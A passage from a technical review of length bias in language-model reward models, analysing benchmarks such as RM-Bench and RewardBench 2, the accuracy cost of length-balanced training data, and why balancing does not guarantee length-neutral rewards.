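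More recent reward models can still have a large bonus. For the Gemma model that Wang and colleagues trained in 2026, $s$ fell from 0.67 to 0.23 after patterning, while $m$ hardly changed (0.54 to 0.50). They also quote results for SteerRM, which reduces style bias without retraining. On one reward model, it raised Hard accuracy by 10.3 points, lowered Easy accuracy by 5.5 and barely changed Normal accuracy. According to Wang and colleagues, the most robust models on this benchmark are a series trained on 26 million curated pairs, so the 2024 scores are no longer the best that reward models can do.

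RM-Bench's Hard pairs mix length with formatting. One of the three kinds compares a concise right answer with a detailed wrong one, both in plain text, so the only difference in style is length. In another, the wrong answer adds only Markdown, and in the third it adds both detail and Markdown. In chat, concise answers average 40 tokens, while detailed ones average 351 when right and 406 when wrong, a roughly ninefold increase. Markdown then adds about 20%. In code, Markdown adds only 6%, so a low score on code pairs that differ only in Markdown probably reflects formatting more than length. Studies of length bias should report the plain-text comparisons of concise and detailed answers separately from the Hard average.

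The Normal pairs are also not always matched in length, although both answers share a style. In chat, the wrong detailed answers are 16% longer than the right ones on average, which puts a model biased toward longer answers at a disadvantage even on these pairs. In mathematics, the difference is less than 1%.

A 40-token summary of a 351-token answer must leave out most of the explanation, but the benchmark still counts it as better than a full answer with a factual error. This rule makes sense when correctness matters most, but a reader who wanted the explanation might sometimes prefer the longer answer. In those cases, a low Hard score reflects a different view of quality as well as a bias.

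### The Length Effect

Bu and colleagues measure how far a reward model's accuracy moves when they change the lengths of both responses in opposite directions. They lengthen the chosen response and shorten the rejected one, then do the reverse, and compare the two accuracies:

$$\text{Length Effect} = \big|\,\mathrm{Acc}(\text{chosen lengthened, rejected shortened}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{chosen shortened, rejected lengthened})\,\big|$$

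A model that is right on 85% of pairs in the first condition and 55% in the second has a Length Effect of 0.30. A scorer that ignores length and judges content perfectly would get 0 if the edits left the content intact, while the token-counting scorer would get 1 if the edits reversed every length gap. In RM-Bench, the two comparisons between a concise answer and a plain detailed one give much the same measure without further rewriting.

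Because the score is an absolute value, a model that favours long responses can get the same score as one that favours short ones. Keeping the sign distinguishes them, with a positive score indicating a preference for long responses. This matters for debiased models, which may have been overcorrected to favour short ones.

How the responses are edited matters more, and Bu and colleagues do not describe how they lengthened or shortened them. If shortening removes useful content, even a reward model with no length bias will score the shortened response lower. Its accuracy will then rise when the rejected response is shortened and fall when the chosen response is shortened, which makes the Length Effect positive. Removing only repetition and filler would avoid most of this problem, but many good answers contain too little of either to be shortened much.

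A value of zero may also be the wrong target. Bu and colleagues argue that some prompts, such as requests to explain something to a five-year-old, call for longer answers, while others, such as a question about what makes garlic spicy, need only a direct reply. They calculate the Length Effect for each of four categories of the SHP preference dataset (academia, cooking, baking and legal advice) and compare it with the correlation between human ratings and length in that category. Their reward model, which adjusts the weight it gives to length depending on the prompt, follows the human pattern across categories more closely than a standard model or ODIN does.

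This comparison can reveal that a model ignores differences between types of question, but it can't show how large the Length Effect should be. The Length Effect is a difference between two accuracies, so a value of 0.3 isn't comparable to a human correlation of 0.3. Human raters may also use length as a shortcut, and a model that followed them more closely would then reproduce their bias.

Bu and colleagues divide WebGPT more crudely, calling every pair with a shorter chosen answer "length-neutral" and all other pairs "length-sensitive". These labels don't establish how long an answer the question required, because annotators can choose a short answer when the long one is wrong, or a long answer when one sentence would have been enough. The figures are useful as accuracy stratified by whether the chosen answer was shorter, but they shouldn't be read as accuracy on two types of question.

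### Length in general benchmarks

General benchmarks test many abilities at once, and their main scores are usually broken down by subject. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts from six domains. In most of them, the reward model has to rank one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 25%. Results are reported by domain, and a model's final score is the average of its six domain scores.

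A length preference probably affects these scores differently across domains. In the safety domain, only the correct response refuses the request, such as one for a guide to building a tattoo gun. Since refusals are often short, the token-counting scorer would probably do worse than chance there. In the factuality domain, it might do better or worse, depending on which models wrote the correct answers. These effects can cancel out when the scores are averaged across domains.

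A good average score on RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench does not rule out length bias. Average scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.96 across 17 reward models, but this falls to about 0.78 without three deliberately poor models, which Malik and colleagues trained on reversed labels as a control. More importantly, RM-Bench's average can hide length bias that its splits reveal, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

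The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 comes close to a direct test of length bias. Its questions have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the reward margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread of rewards among the right ones. If the right answers differed only in length, a large spread would be direct evidence of length bias.

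Long-form RewardBench, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues built alongside their test with inserted errors, does report lengths. They excluded responses under 200 tokens.

| Subset | Mean chosen (tokens) | Mean rejected (tokens) | Chosen longer by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 1,463 | 1,013 | 44% |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 995 | 640 | 55% |
| Chat | 2,286 | 1,719 | 33% |
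| Writing | 2,779 | 2,090 | 33% |
| Reasoning | 6,182 | 5,878 | 5% |
| Overall | 3,208 | 2,741 | 17% |

The overall difference of 17% is smaller than the difference in most subsets, because the reasoning answers are both very long and nearly equal in length. In chat and writing, a few extremely long responses may be raising the rejected average. The longest rejected responses there have more than 32,000 tokens, while the longest chosen ones have 8,387 in chat and 10,631 in writing.

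Huang and colleagues argue that this need not indicate a verbosity bias, since long-form tasks call for detail and longer responses often contain more useful information. That is reasonable, but GPT-4o scored the responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its choices in every subset except reasoning, and language-model judges tend to score longer answers higher. In the reasoning subset, where the labels depend on whether the solution is correct, the difference is only 5%. This smaller difference is consistent with a bias in the judges, but also with a real need for detail in the other tasks.

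Whichever explanation is right, a reward model that scores longer responses higher has an advantage in those four subsets. Publishing the token-counting scorer's accuracy on each subset would show how large the advantage is. Each prompt has one chosen and three rejected responses, so the scorer would get about 25% if length were unrelated to the labels. A reward model's lead over the scorer would be much easier to interpret than the model's accuracy alone.

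### How many pairs a test needs

Dividing a test set by length leaves fewer pairs in each part. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, an approximate 95% interval is

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For accuracy near 50% measured on 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 7 points either way. For the difference in accuracy between two groups of that size, it is nearly 10 points either way. A reward model that scores 60% on pairs where the chosen response is longer and 52% on pairs where it is shorter might therefore have no length preference. Narrowing the interval for one group to 2 points either way takes about 2,400 pairs.

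The test set of Zhao and colleagues is large enough to show the main effects. The remaining differences for FiMi-RM have intervals of about ±2.6 points, so the 7.9-point difference with Qwen is clearly above zero, while the 2.7-point difference with Gemma barely is. RM-Bench has only 129 chat prompts. Its Normal score uses three pairs per prompt, but these contain versions of the same two answers, so they provide less information than 387 independent pairs would. At a score of 50%, the interval is somewhere between ±5 and ±9 points.

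Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. If two models disagree on 10% of 200 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference in their accuracy is about 4 percentage points either way.

Accuracy varies between training runs, and a larger test set does not remove this variation. Across Wang and colleagues' five runs of patterning with three targets, the standard deviation of accuracy was 3.0 points on Easy and 2.5 on Hard, but only 0.4 on Normal. A single run can therefore show fairly reliably how well a method separates right from wrong, but much less reliably how far it reduces the style preference.

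### What a reward model report should include

A developer can calculate most of the necessary figures from an existing test set. At a minimum, a report should give:

- the number of test pairs and the token-counting scorer's accuracy on them, so that readers know how much length alone could achieve
- accuracy on longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs, with the number of pairs and an interval for each, and the same two figures for pairs with large length gaps
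- accuracy on length-matched pairs, with the tolerance used for matching
- accuracy with a detailed right answer against a concise wrong one, and with the lengths reversed, keeping the formatting plain
- the within-prompt correlation between reward and length, calculated on several responses from the policy that the reward model will train
- the mean length of the response that the reward model picks in best-of-N sampling, next to the mean length of all N candidates
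- the spread of these figures over at least three training runs, if the report claims that a method reduces length bias

The two figures based on the policy's own responses are included because a fixed test set may contain nothing like what the policy writes. Zhao and colleagues report the length of the responses selected in best-of-8 sampling. With Gemma, the standard reward model picked responses averaging 179 tokens, while FiMi-RM picked responses averaging 123. This difference does not show in their overall accuracies, which were 66.4% and 67.3%.

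## How much accuracy does balancing cost, and is the loss real?

Reward models trained on length-balanced data usually label fewer held-out pairs correctly than models trained on the full data, with reported losses ranging from almost nothing to nearly nine percentage points. The balanced model may still be just as good at judging responses. The test pairs remain unbalanced, so a model that favours long responses labels some of them correctly because of length alone, and a balanced model loses that advantage.

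### Accuracy before and after balancing

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama 7B reward models on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, with and without length balancing in 10-token bins. They tested each model on held-out pairs from the same dataset (about 1,600 for WebGPT, 10,000 for Stack and apparently 2,600 for RLCD).

Bu and colleagues repeated the procedure on WebGPT with the same bin width. Their main base model was Vicuna 7B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on conversations shared by users. They also tried Vicuna 13B and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. They ran two further tests on Stack and RM-static, a set of human-labelled conversations from Anthropic. They call these tests out-of-distribution, so the reward models were presumably still the ones trained on WebGPT.

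In the table, the Llama 7B rows come from Singhal and colleagues and the rest from Bu and colleagues. The changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Base model | Trained on | Tested on | Full data | Balanced data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | WebGPT | WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | −8.9 |
| Llama 7B | Stack | Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | −8.1 |
| Llama 7B | RLCD | RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | −6.9 |
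| Vicuna 7B | WebGPT | WebGPT | 62.2% | 59.1% | −3.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | WebGPT | RM-static | 63.4% | 63.3% | −0.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | WebGPT | Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | WebGPT | WebGPT | 64.5% | 61.0% | −3.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | WebGPT | WebGPT | 63.3% | 57.6% | −5.7 |

The balanced Llama 7B model gets only 52.6% accuracy on WebGPT. With 1,600 test pairs, the 95% interval is about 2.4 points either way, so the model may be barely better than chance. Always choosing the longer response is more accurate, at 55.7%.

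Bu and colleagues' balanced model scored 6.5 points higher than Singhal and colleagues' on the same dataset, although the two groups' models trained on the full data were less than a point apart. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note the discrepancy in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a survey and theory of methods for reducing reward model biases, but do not explain it. Both groups balanced the data in the same way and should have lost about the same number of pairs, so the difference more likely comes from the base model or the training. Singhal and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the evaluation pairs stopped rising, which could have been too early for a model that learns slowly at first. Neither group reports how much accuracy varies between training runs, so a single bad run could also explain the difference.

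### Fewer training pairs

A drop in accuracy after balancing can have three causes:

- The model has fewer pairs to learn from.
- The model has lost a shortcut that still earns points on an unbalanced test set.
- People really do prefer fuller answers in many cases, and the model has stopped sharing that preference.

To measure the effect of having fewer pairs, researchers can train another reward model on a random subsample of the same size as the balanced dataset. With all accuracies measured on the same test pairs, the drop then splits into two parts:

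$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{balanced}} = (A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{random}}) + (A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{balanced}})$$

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by having fewer pairs, and the second is the accuracy lost by removing those particular pairs. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Bu and colleagues report a model trained on a random subsample. Zhang and colleagues did compare against random sampling, but they measured policies, not reward model accuracy.

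Experiments on dataset size give a rough idea of what the missing control would show. *WebGPT* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that doubling the number of comparisons raised reward model accuracy by about 1.8%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a gain of about 1.1% per doubling for comparisons of summaries.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) examines four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and finds that the gain depends on the dataset. Gains were largest on SafeRLHF, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling depending on the model, and 7-billion-parameter models gained less than smaller ones.

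If these percentages are percentage points, and if the same rate $g$ applies to fractions of a doubling, keeping a share $k$ of the pairs should cost

$$g \log_2 \frac{1}{k}$$

The next table applies this to the largest share of pairs that balancing could have kept in each dataset, given its length heuristic accuracy.

| Dataset | Largest share kept | Expected loss at 1.8 points per doubling | Expected loss at 4.7 points per doubling | Observed loss |
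|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 89% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| Stack | 81% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| RLCD | 74% | 0.8 | 2.1 | 6.9 |

The true share of pairs that survive balancing is probably lower, but it would have to be far lower to explain the results. If each doubling of the data adds 1.8 points, a loss of 8.9 points would mean that only 3% of the WebGPT pairs survived. Even Bu and colleagues' smaller loss of 3.2 points would mean that balancing discarded about 70% of the data. Having fewer pairs probably explains a point or two of the loss at most.

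This estimate assumes that the discarded pairs are typical. Balancing tends to remove pairs with large length gaps, and some of those may be easy pairs from which a model learns a lot. A random subsample would keep a proportional share of them, so the effect of losing them would show up in the second bracket.

### A shortcut that the test set still rewards

One can also work out how many points a length preference could have earned on an unbalanced test set. Suppose that a balanced model ignores length and labels a share $a$ of the test pairs correctly. Length helps it most if it is certain, and right, about some pairs and merely guesses on the others. It must then be guessing on a share $2(1-a)$ of the pairs, half of them correctly. If it chose the longer response whenever it would otherwise guess, it would get a share $p$ of those pairs right, where $p$ is the length heuristic accuracy.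 Its overall accuracy would rise by

$$2(1-a)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = (1-a)(2p-1)$$

For Singhal and colleagues' models, this comes to 5.4 points on WebGPT, 7.3 on Stack and 7.0 on RLCD, if the test pairs are as imbalanced as the full datasets. Losing length as a tie-breaker could therefore explain all of the drop on RLCD and nearly all of it on Stack, but only about 60% of it on WebGPT.

Those figures are the most accuracy that a simple preference for the longer response could add. A real reward model's confidence varies from pair to pair, which reduces how much length helps. If its reward margins follow a normal distribution, as in the earlier calculation for RM-Bench, the best fixed bonus for the longer response adds only 3.2 points on WebGPT, 2.3 on Stack and 1.8 on RLCD. A more elaborate length rule could do better, for instance if longer responses win mainly at certain length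 gaps or for certain kinds of prompt. The RLCD model also kept much of its length preference after balancing, so it can't have lost all the accuracy that length was adding.

Bu and colleagues' tests on three datasets provide some evidence that balancing lowers accuracy because the model can no longer use length as a shortcut. The drop was 3.2 points on WebGPT, 6.5 on Stack and almost nothing on RM-static. If they tested the same two reward models on all three datasets, the number of training pairs lost was the same each time and can't by itself explain these differences. On Stack, the model trained on the full data scored 60.7%, hardly more than the 59.6% from always choosing the longer response, so it may have been relying mostly on length.

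Accuracy held up on RM-static, even though Zhao and colleagues took their test set from the same collection and the chosen response was longer in 58% of its pairs. Losing a length preference should therefore have lowered accuracy there too, but the balanced model still tended to give longer responses higher rewards on RM-static, which it did not do on Stack.

Accuracy on a length-balanced test set would be a direct check on whether the loss is real. Neither group reports it, but Bu and colleagues give enough detail to approximate it.

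### Failure rates on longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs

Bu and colleagues report the failure rate (the share of pairs that the model labels wrongly) of each of their main WebGPT models separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. Balancing lowered the failure rate from 64.2% to 37.2% when the chosen response was shorter, but raised it from 19.5% to 44.3% when the chosen response was longer.

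Weighting the two groups equally approximates a balanced test set, although the gaps may still be larger in one group than in the other. The table also includes ODIN and Bu and colleagues' adaptive model. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Reward model | Failures, longer-chosen | Failures, shorter-chosen | Published accuracy | Accuracy with equal weights | Implied share of longer-chosen pairs |
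|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 19.5% | 64.2% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 59% |
| Balanced data | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.1% | 59.2% | 53% |
| ODIN | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 50% |
| Adaptive | 30.5% | 46.6% | 63.2% | 61.5% | 61% |

When longer-chosen and shorter-chosen test pairs get equal weight, balancing raises accuracy by one point instead of lowering it by 3.2. The balanced model is more accurate whenever longer-chosen pairs make up less than about 52% of the test set.

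The figures are not fully consistent. The implied share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer should be the same for every model tested on the same pairs, but it ranges from 50% to 61%. If the true share were 59%, no published accuracy would be off by more than about half a point. That is a small error in accuracy, but it matters when the gain is only one point.

Sampling error matters more. Bu and colleagues do not give the size of their test set. If it had 1,600 pairs, the interval for the difference between two models would be up to about 3 points either way. The results are therefore compatible with a small loss or a small gain.

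Equal weighting also puts a model with a strong length preference at a disadvantage, because the preference lowers its accuracy on one group more than it raises it on the other. The RM-Bench formulas correct for this by estimating how accurate each model would be on pairs of equal length. They give 59.8% for the model trained on the full data and 59.3% for the balanced one. The bonus for the longer response falls from 0.61 to −0.09 standard deviations of the reward margin. In this experiment, balancing seems to have removed the length preference and left the ability to judge content almost unchanged, so nearly all of the lost accuracy had come from the length preference.

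Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT model may be a different case. They don't report stratified accuracy for it, and losing a length preference probably doesn't explain an accuracy as low as 52.6% on its own.

### Did length deserve those points?

A length-balanced test set can show how much of a reward model's accuracy comes from favouring longer answers, but not whether favouring them is justified. If readers choose longer answers because they contain more of what they need, a model that favours length will often match their choices for a good reason. Balancing removes the accuracy gained this way along with any gained by favouring length without good reason.

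Bu and colleagues think that much of the loss is of this kind, because balancing and ODIN suppress length equally for all prompts, including those for which people legitimately want a long answer. Zhao and colleagues, whose method makes rewards less dependent on length, concede in their limitations that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero. They write that people typically rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones in summarisation and open-ended question answering.

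In principle, a reward model trained on balanced data can still learn to reward useful detail, because at every gap size it can learn from the remaining longer-chosen pairs which details make a long answer better. But it no longer learns to favor the longer answer when it can't distinguish the two by content. That default helps most when a model is poor at comparing content, as reward models with accuracies around 60% are.

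Bu and colleagues' alternative is to keep the presumption for some prompts. Their adaptive model has one output for quality, $q$, and one for length, $\ell$, and a third that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$R(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Training pushes $\ell$ to correlate with response length and $q$ not to, while $w$ learns from the preference labels. The adaptive model was more accurate than the balanced one in all five of their comparisons. Against the model trained in the ordinary way on the full data, the results are mixed:

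| Base model and test set | Ordinary | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, WebGPT | 62.2% | 63.2% |
| Vicuna 7B, RM-static | 63.4% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna 7B, Stack | 60.7% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, WebGPT | 64.5% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna 13B, WebGPT | 63.3% | 62.9% |

This shows that a reward model can rely less on length than an ordinary one while losing less accuracy than it would with full balancing, but not that adapting to the prompt is the reason. The same model with a constant $w$ would also keep part of the length preference and might do just as well, but Bu and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also describe the adaptive model's losses on longer-chosen pairs as minimal, although its failure rate on those pairs rose from 19.5% to 30.5%.

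### A circular test

The main evidence for their argument is that balancing more than doubles failures on "length-sensitive" data. But that label only means that the shorter response did not win, so the same question could be length-sensitive in one pair and length-neutral in another.

With these labels, the result is almost automatic, because weakening a preference for long responses must raise failures where the longer response won and lower them where the shorter one did, even if no prompt in the dataset calls for a long answer. If the model trained on the full data kept the same judgement of content and only its length bonus fell from 0.61 to −0.09, the RM-Bench formulas predict that it would fail on 43.7% of longer-chosen pairs and 36.7% of shorter-chosen ones. These predictions are close to the balanced model's actual rates of 44.3% and 37.2%.

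Lamparth and colleagues cite the doubled failure rate as evidence that suppressing length can remove informative content. The claim may well be true, but the failure rate can't support it.

A better test would ask people who haven't seen the responses to rate how long an answer each question needs. If Bu and colleagues are right, longer responses should win more often on the questions rated as needing long answers, and balancing should reduce accuracy mainly on those questions. Their Length Effect comparison groups questions by topic, but it doesn't measure how much balancing reduces accuracy in each group.

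As another control, researchers could take test pairs in which the chosen response is longer, cut only repetition and filler from that response, and ask new annotators to compare the two again. If the annotators still prefer the trimmed response, its content was better, and a balanced model that ranks it lower has lost real accuracy. If their preference disappears, the original label probably reflected length. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Bu and colleagues tried this.

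Wang and colleagues ran a comparable test of their reweighting method by restoring the weights of pairs in which a full answer beats a refusal. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on harmless requests, so at least part of that loss was real.

### When a correct answer loses for being long

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because we can check which answer is right regardless of whether people like long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They had a Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

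A reward model without length bias should prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or verbose. These two rates differed significantly for all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. An older model favoured verbose solutions, but several recent ones were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long right one. Neither an unbalanced test set nor annotators who like long answers can explain this loss of accuracy.

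Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers curating the training data to remove a preference for verbosity. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because they did not compare these models with versions trained on uncurated data. The curation also involved more than length balancing, so the result shows that correcting for length can go too far but doesn't show that length balancing usually does.

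They then found and removed the direction in each model's activations that separates verbose correct solutions from concise ones. This shrank the gap without lowering accuracy on concise solutions. The recent models could evidently still distinguish many right answers from wrong ones, but their bias toward brevity sometimes outweighed correctness.

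## Why does balanced data not guarantee a length-neutral reward model?

Balancing by length stops length from predicting which response won in the training pairs. However, length remains correlated with other features that a reward model learns, such as how complete an answer is or whether it contains a list. A model that rewards those features can therefore still score longer responses higher or lower when they come from another source.

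### Correlations before and after balancing

Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between reward and length before and after balancing each of their three datasets. Bu and colleagues did the same on WebGPT with three base models. They also tested on RM-static and Stack, presumably with the reward models they had trained on WebGPT.

| Study | Base model | Responses scored | Measure | Full data | Balanced data |
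|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal et al. | Llama 7B | WebGPT | Pearson, within prompt | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Singhal et al. | Llama 7B | Stack | Pearson, within prompt | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Singhal et al. | Llama 7B | RLCD | Pearson, within prompt | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Bu et al. | Vicuna 7B | WebGPT | Spearman | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Bu et al. | Vicuna 7B | RM-static | Spearman | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Bu et al. | Vicuna 7B | Stack | Spearman | 0.36 | −0.05 |
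| Bu et al. | Llama 3 8B | WebGPT | Spearman | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Bu et al. | Vicuna 13B | WebGPT | Spearman | 0.27 | −0.04 |

The two groups' figures are not directly comparable, but the change within each row is still informative. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it also captures curved relationships, and Bu and colleagues do not say whether they computed it within prompts or across all prompts together.

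In six of the eight rows, balancing brought the correlation to within 0.13 of zero, but some of these results are weaker evidence than they appear. Singhal and colleagues' balanced WebGPT model was barely more accurate than chance, and a reward that is mostly noise would have little correlation with length anyway. The Stack result is better evidence because that model still labelled 61.9% of pairs correctly.

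The two exceptions, RLCD and RM-static, both draw on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations. RLCD takes its prompts from the collection, and RM-static is a subset of it. In short conversational replies, a longer answer may often be more helpful. RLCD responses average only 45 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues found that the reward from a standard model rose with length up to about 100 tokens before levelling off. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model for harmlessness on Anthropic's data, and its rewards had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3. A short response, such as a refusal, is often harmless, so the sign of the correlation seems to depend on which quality the labels measure.

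Coarse bins may have contributed to the result on RLCD, since chosen responses can still be a few tokens longer than rejected ones within a 10-token bin. They can't explain the RM-static result if the reward model came from WebGPT, because the same model would then have had correlations of −0.11 on WebGPT, −0.05 on Stack and 0.32 on RM-static. The correlation depends on both the reward model and the responses, so a value near zero on one set of responses doesn't guarantee a value near zero on another.

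### What training dynamics reveal

Singhal and colleagues use the confidence scores from their truncation method to explain why length bias can survive balancing. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, while the model's confident predictions, both right and wrong, followed length. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where mean confidence was spread evenly above and below zero. On Stack and RLCD, the model tended to end up correctly ranking the pairs whose confidence changed most during training, which suggests that those datasets contain more to learn besides length.

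Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to learn deeper features and that a small number of easy pairs can dominate training, even after balancing. The plots don't quite establish this, because any model that uses length would produce the same pattern. For example, the artificial reward model $R = w \cdot \text{length}$ is confidently right on every longer-chosen pair and confidently wrong on every shorter-chosen one, whether it learned $w$ from a few pairs or from all of them. Singhal and colleagues do not mention repeating the study on balanced data. Also, if easy, length-driven pairs made the bias persist, it should have persisted on WebGPT, but it persisted on RLCD instead.

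With balanced data, easy pairs might even lead the model to favour shorter responses. Suppose a dataset has 500 longer-chosen and 500 shorter-chosen pairs, and 100 of these pairs are easy because their content makes the better response obvious. If 70 of the easy pairs are longer-chosen, the other 900 pairs include 430 longer-chosen and 470 shorter-chosen. Once the model labels the easy pairs confidently, their gradients shrink, and the remaining pairs push it to reward shorter responses. The slightly negative correlations for WebGPT and Stack would be consistent with this.

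### Length still goes with quality

Balancing removes the correlation between length and the label, but longer responses may still be better on average. A simple linear example shows the consequence. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates the mechanism but not the size of the effect in practice.

In a hypothetical balanced dataset, the two responses in each pair are in random order. Each pair has a quality difference (the first response's quality minus the second's), a length difference calculated the same way, and a label of +1 if the first response won and −1 if the second did. All three variables are rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The quality difference has a correlation of 0.4 with the length difference and 0.3 with the label. The length difference has no correlation with the label because the dataset is balanced.

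Now fit a reward $w_q \cdot \text{quality} + w_\ell \cdot \text{length}$ to the labels by least squares, which is simpler than the Bradley–Terry loss. The weights solve

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_q \\ w_\ell \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so $w_q \approx 0.36$ and $w_\ell \approx -0.14$. The model has learned to penalise length. In this dataset, longer responses are better on average but win no more often than shorter ones. Between two equally good responses, the shorter one must therefore win more often, and the fitted weights reflect this.

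On the balanced data, the penalty on length exactly offsets the reward that long responses earn for their quality, so reward and length are uncorrelated. But the offset depends on how closely quality and length go together. If their correlation is $r$ in the training data and $r'$ among the responses that the model later scores, the correlation between reward and length becomes

$$\frac{r' - r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2 - 2rr'}}$$

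With $r = 0.4$, this correlation is zero when $r'$ is also 0.4. For the same reward model, it is −0.29 if quality and length correlate at only 0.1 in the new responses, perhaps because many of them contain padding. It is +0.39 if quality and length correlate at 0.7, perhaps because short answers are often incomplete.

By the formula's rough estimate, a balanced model could reach the RLCD result's correlation of 0.62 in this way only if quality and length correlated at least 0.62 in the scored responses or were negatively correlated in the training pairs. A correlation of 0.62 between quality and length seems high but possible for very short replies. The shift may not have been the only cause of the RLCD result.

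A reward model that is worse at detecting quality would learn a smaller length penalty. If its estimate of quality had a correlation of only 0.2 with length and 0.15 with the label, the weight on length would be about −0.03.

### The reason longer responses won

One can also work out the learned penalty directly from the balancing procedure. Suppose that a bin has $L$ longer-chosen pairs and $S$ shorter-chosen ones, with $L > S$. Subsampling keeps each longer-chosen pair with probability $S/L$, regardless of its content. For any given content, this multiplies the odds that the longer response is the chosen one by $S/L$. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is the logarithm of those odds, so the best-fitting difference shifts by

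$$\log\frac{S}{L}$$

In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the large-gap bin has 270 pairs where the longer response was chosen and 110 where the shorter one was. Balancing this bin lowers the longer response's reward relative to the shorter one's by 0.90, and balancing the medium-gap bin lowers it by 0.38. Weighting the pairs so that both kinds count equally has the same effect.

Whether this shift removes a bias or creates one depends on why the longer responses won. If annotators judged only content and the longer response was better more often, an accurate reward model trained on the full data would need no separate term for length. Training it on the balanced data would add a penalty of 0.90 at large gaps, and the model would score some worse answers higher because they are short. If length had nothing to do with quality and annotators liked long answers for their own sake, the shift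 would roughly cancel their preference, and the result would be close to neutral. The counts in the bin are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to determine which one applies.

Lamparth and colleagues generalize this dependence on the scored responses. They define a reward's linear reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of its best linear approximation in those features, calculated over a particular distribution of responses. With length as the only feature, the reliance in the linear example is 0 on the balanced data, −0.11 where quality and length have a correlation of 0.1, and +0.11 where the correlation is 0.7. They prove that no score calculated only on the responses used for testing can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias to another feature. They propose also measuring several features on the responses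 of a policy trained against the reward.

### Features that travel with length

Formatting, such as headings and bullet points, can also make reward correlate with length again. The arithmetic in the linear example is unchanged if the amount of formatting replaces quality. Annotators who like lists will still choose them after balancing, because balancing only accounts for token counts. The reward model then learns to reward formatting and slightly penalise length. If formatted responses in a new setting are much longer than plain ones, reward rises with length again.

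Examples, caveats and confident explanations could have the same effect. Lamparth and colleagues report such a shift in a policy trained with a length penalty and unchanged preference data. Its answers became shorter but more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Balanced data might redirect a policy in a similar way, but their experiment doesn't test this.

Developers could balance formatting as well as length by splitting each length bin according to which response has more formatting. This would remove formatting as a source of length bias, but developers would have to discard more pairs, and unmeasured features could still introduce the bias.

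### Opposite preferences that cancel out

A dataset that is balanced overall can also be unbalanced within each type of prompt, for example if longer responses win for explanations and shorter ones win for factual questions. A reward model that learns both patterns may look length-neutral on average. Suppose its within-prompt correlation between reward and length is 0.6 for explanations and −0.6 for factual questions. The mean correlation is zero on a test set with equally many of each, but it rises to 0.36 if 80% of the prompts later given to a policy ask for explanations and the rest are factual questions.

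Such differences between prompts are realistic, since the human preference for length also varied across Bu and colleagues' question categories. An average correlation won't show whether a reward model follows these differences.

Pooling responses over prompts can hide even more of a reward model's length preference. Fein and colleagues tested another group's calibration method, which adjusts rewards using a relation between length and reward fitted over all prompts together, on five reward models that each scored 64 responses per AlpacaEval prompt. The mean absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses were pooled, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 within prompts. In three of the models, the within-prompt correlation changed from positive to negative, reaching −0.23 in one. The within-prompt correlation matters for best-of-N sampling because that procedure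 compares responses to the same prompt.

### How much balancing is enough?

The same difficulty arises when balancing data for features other than length. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing cannot remove every misleading correlation from a language dataset without also removing what a model should learn.

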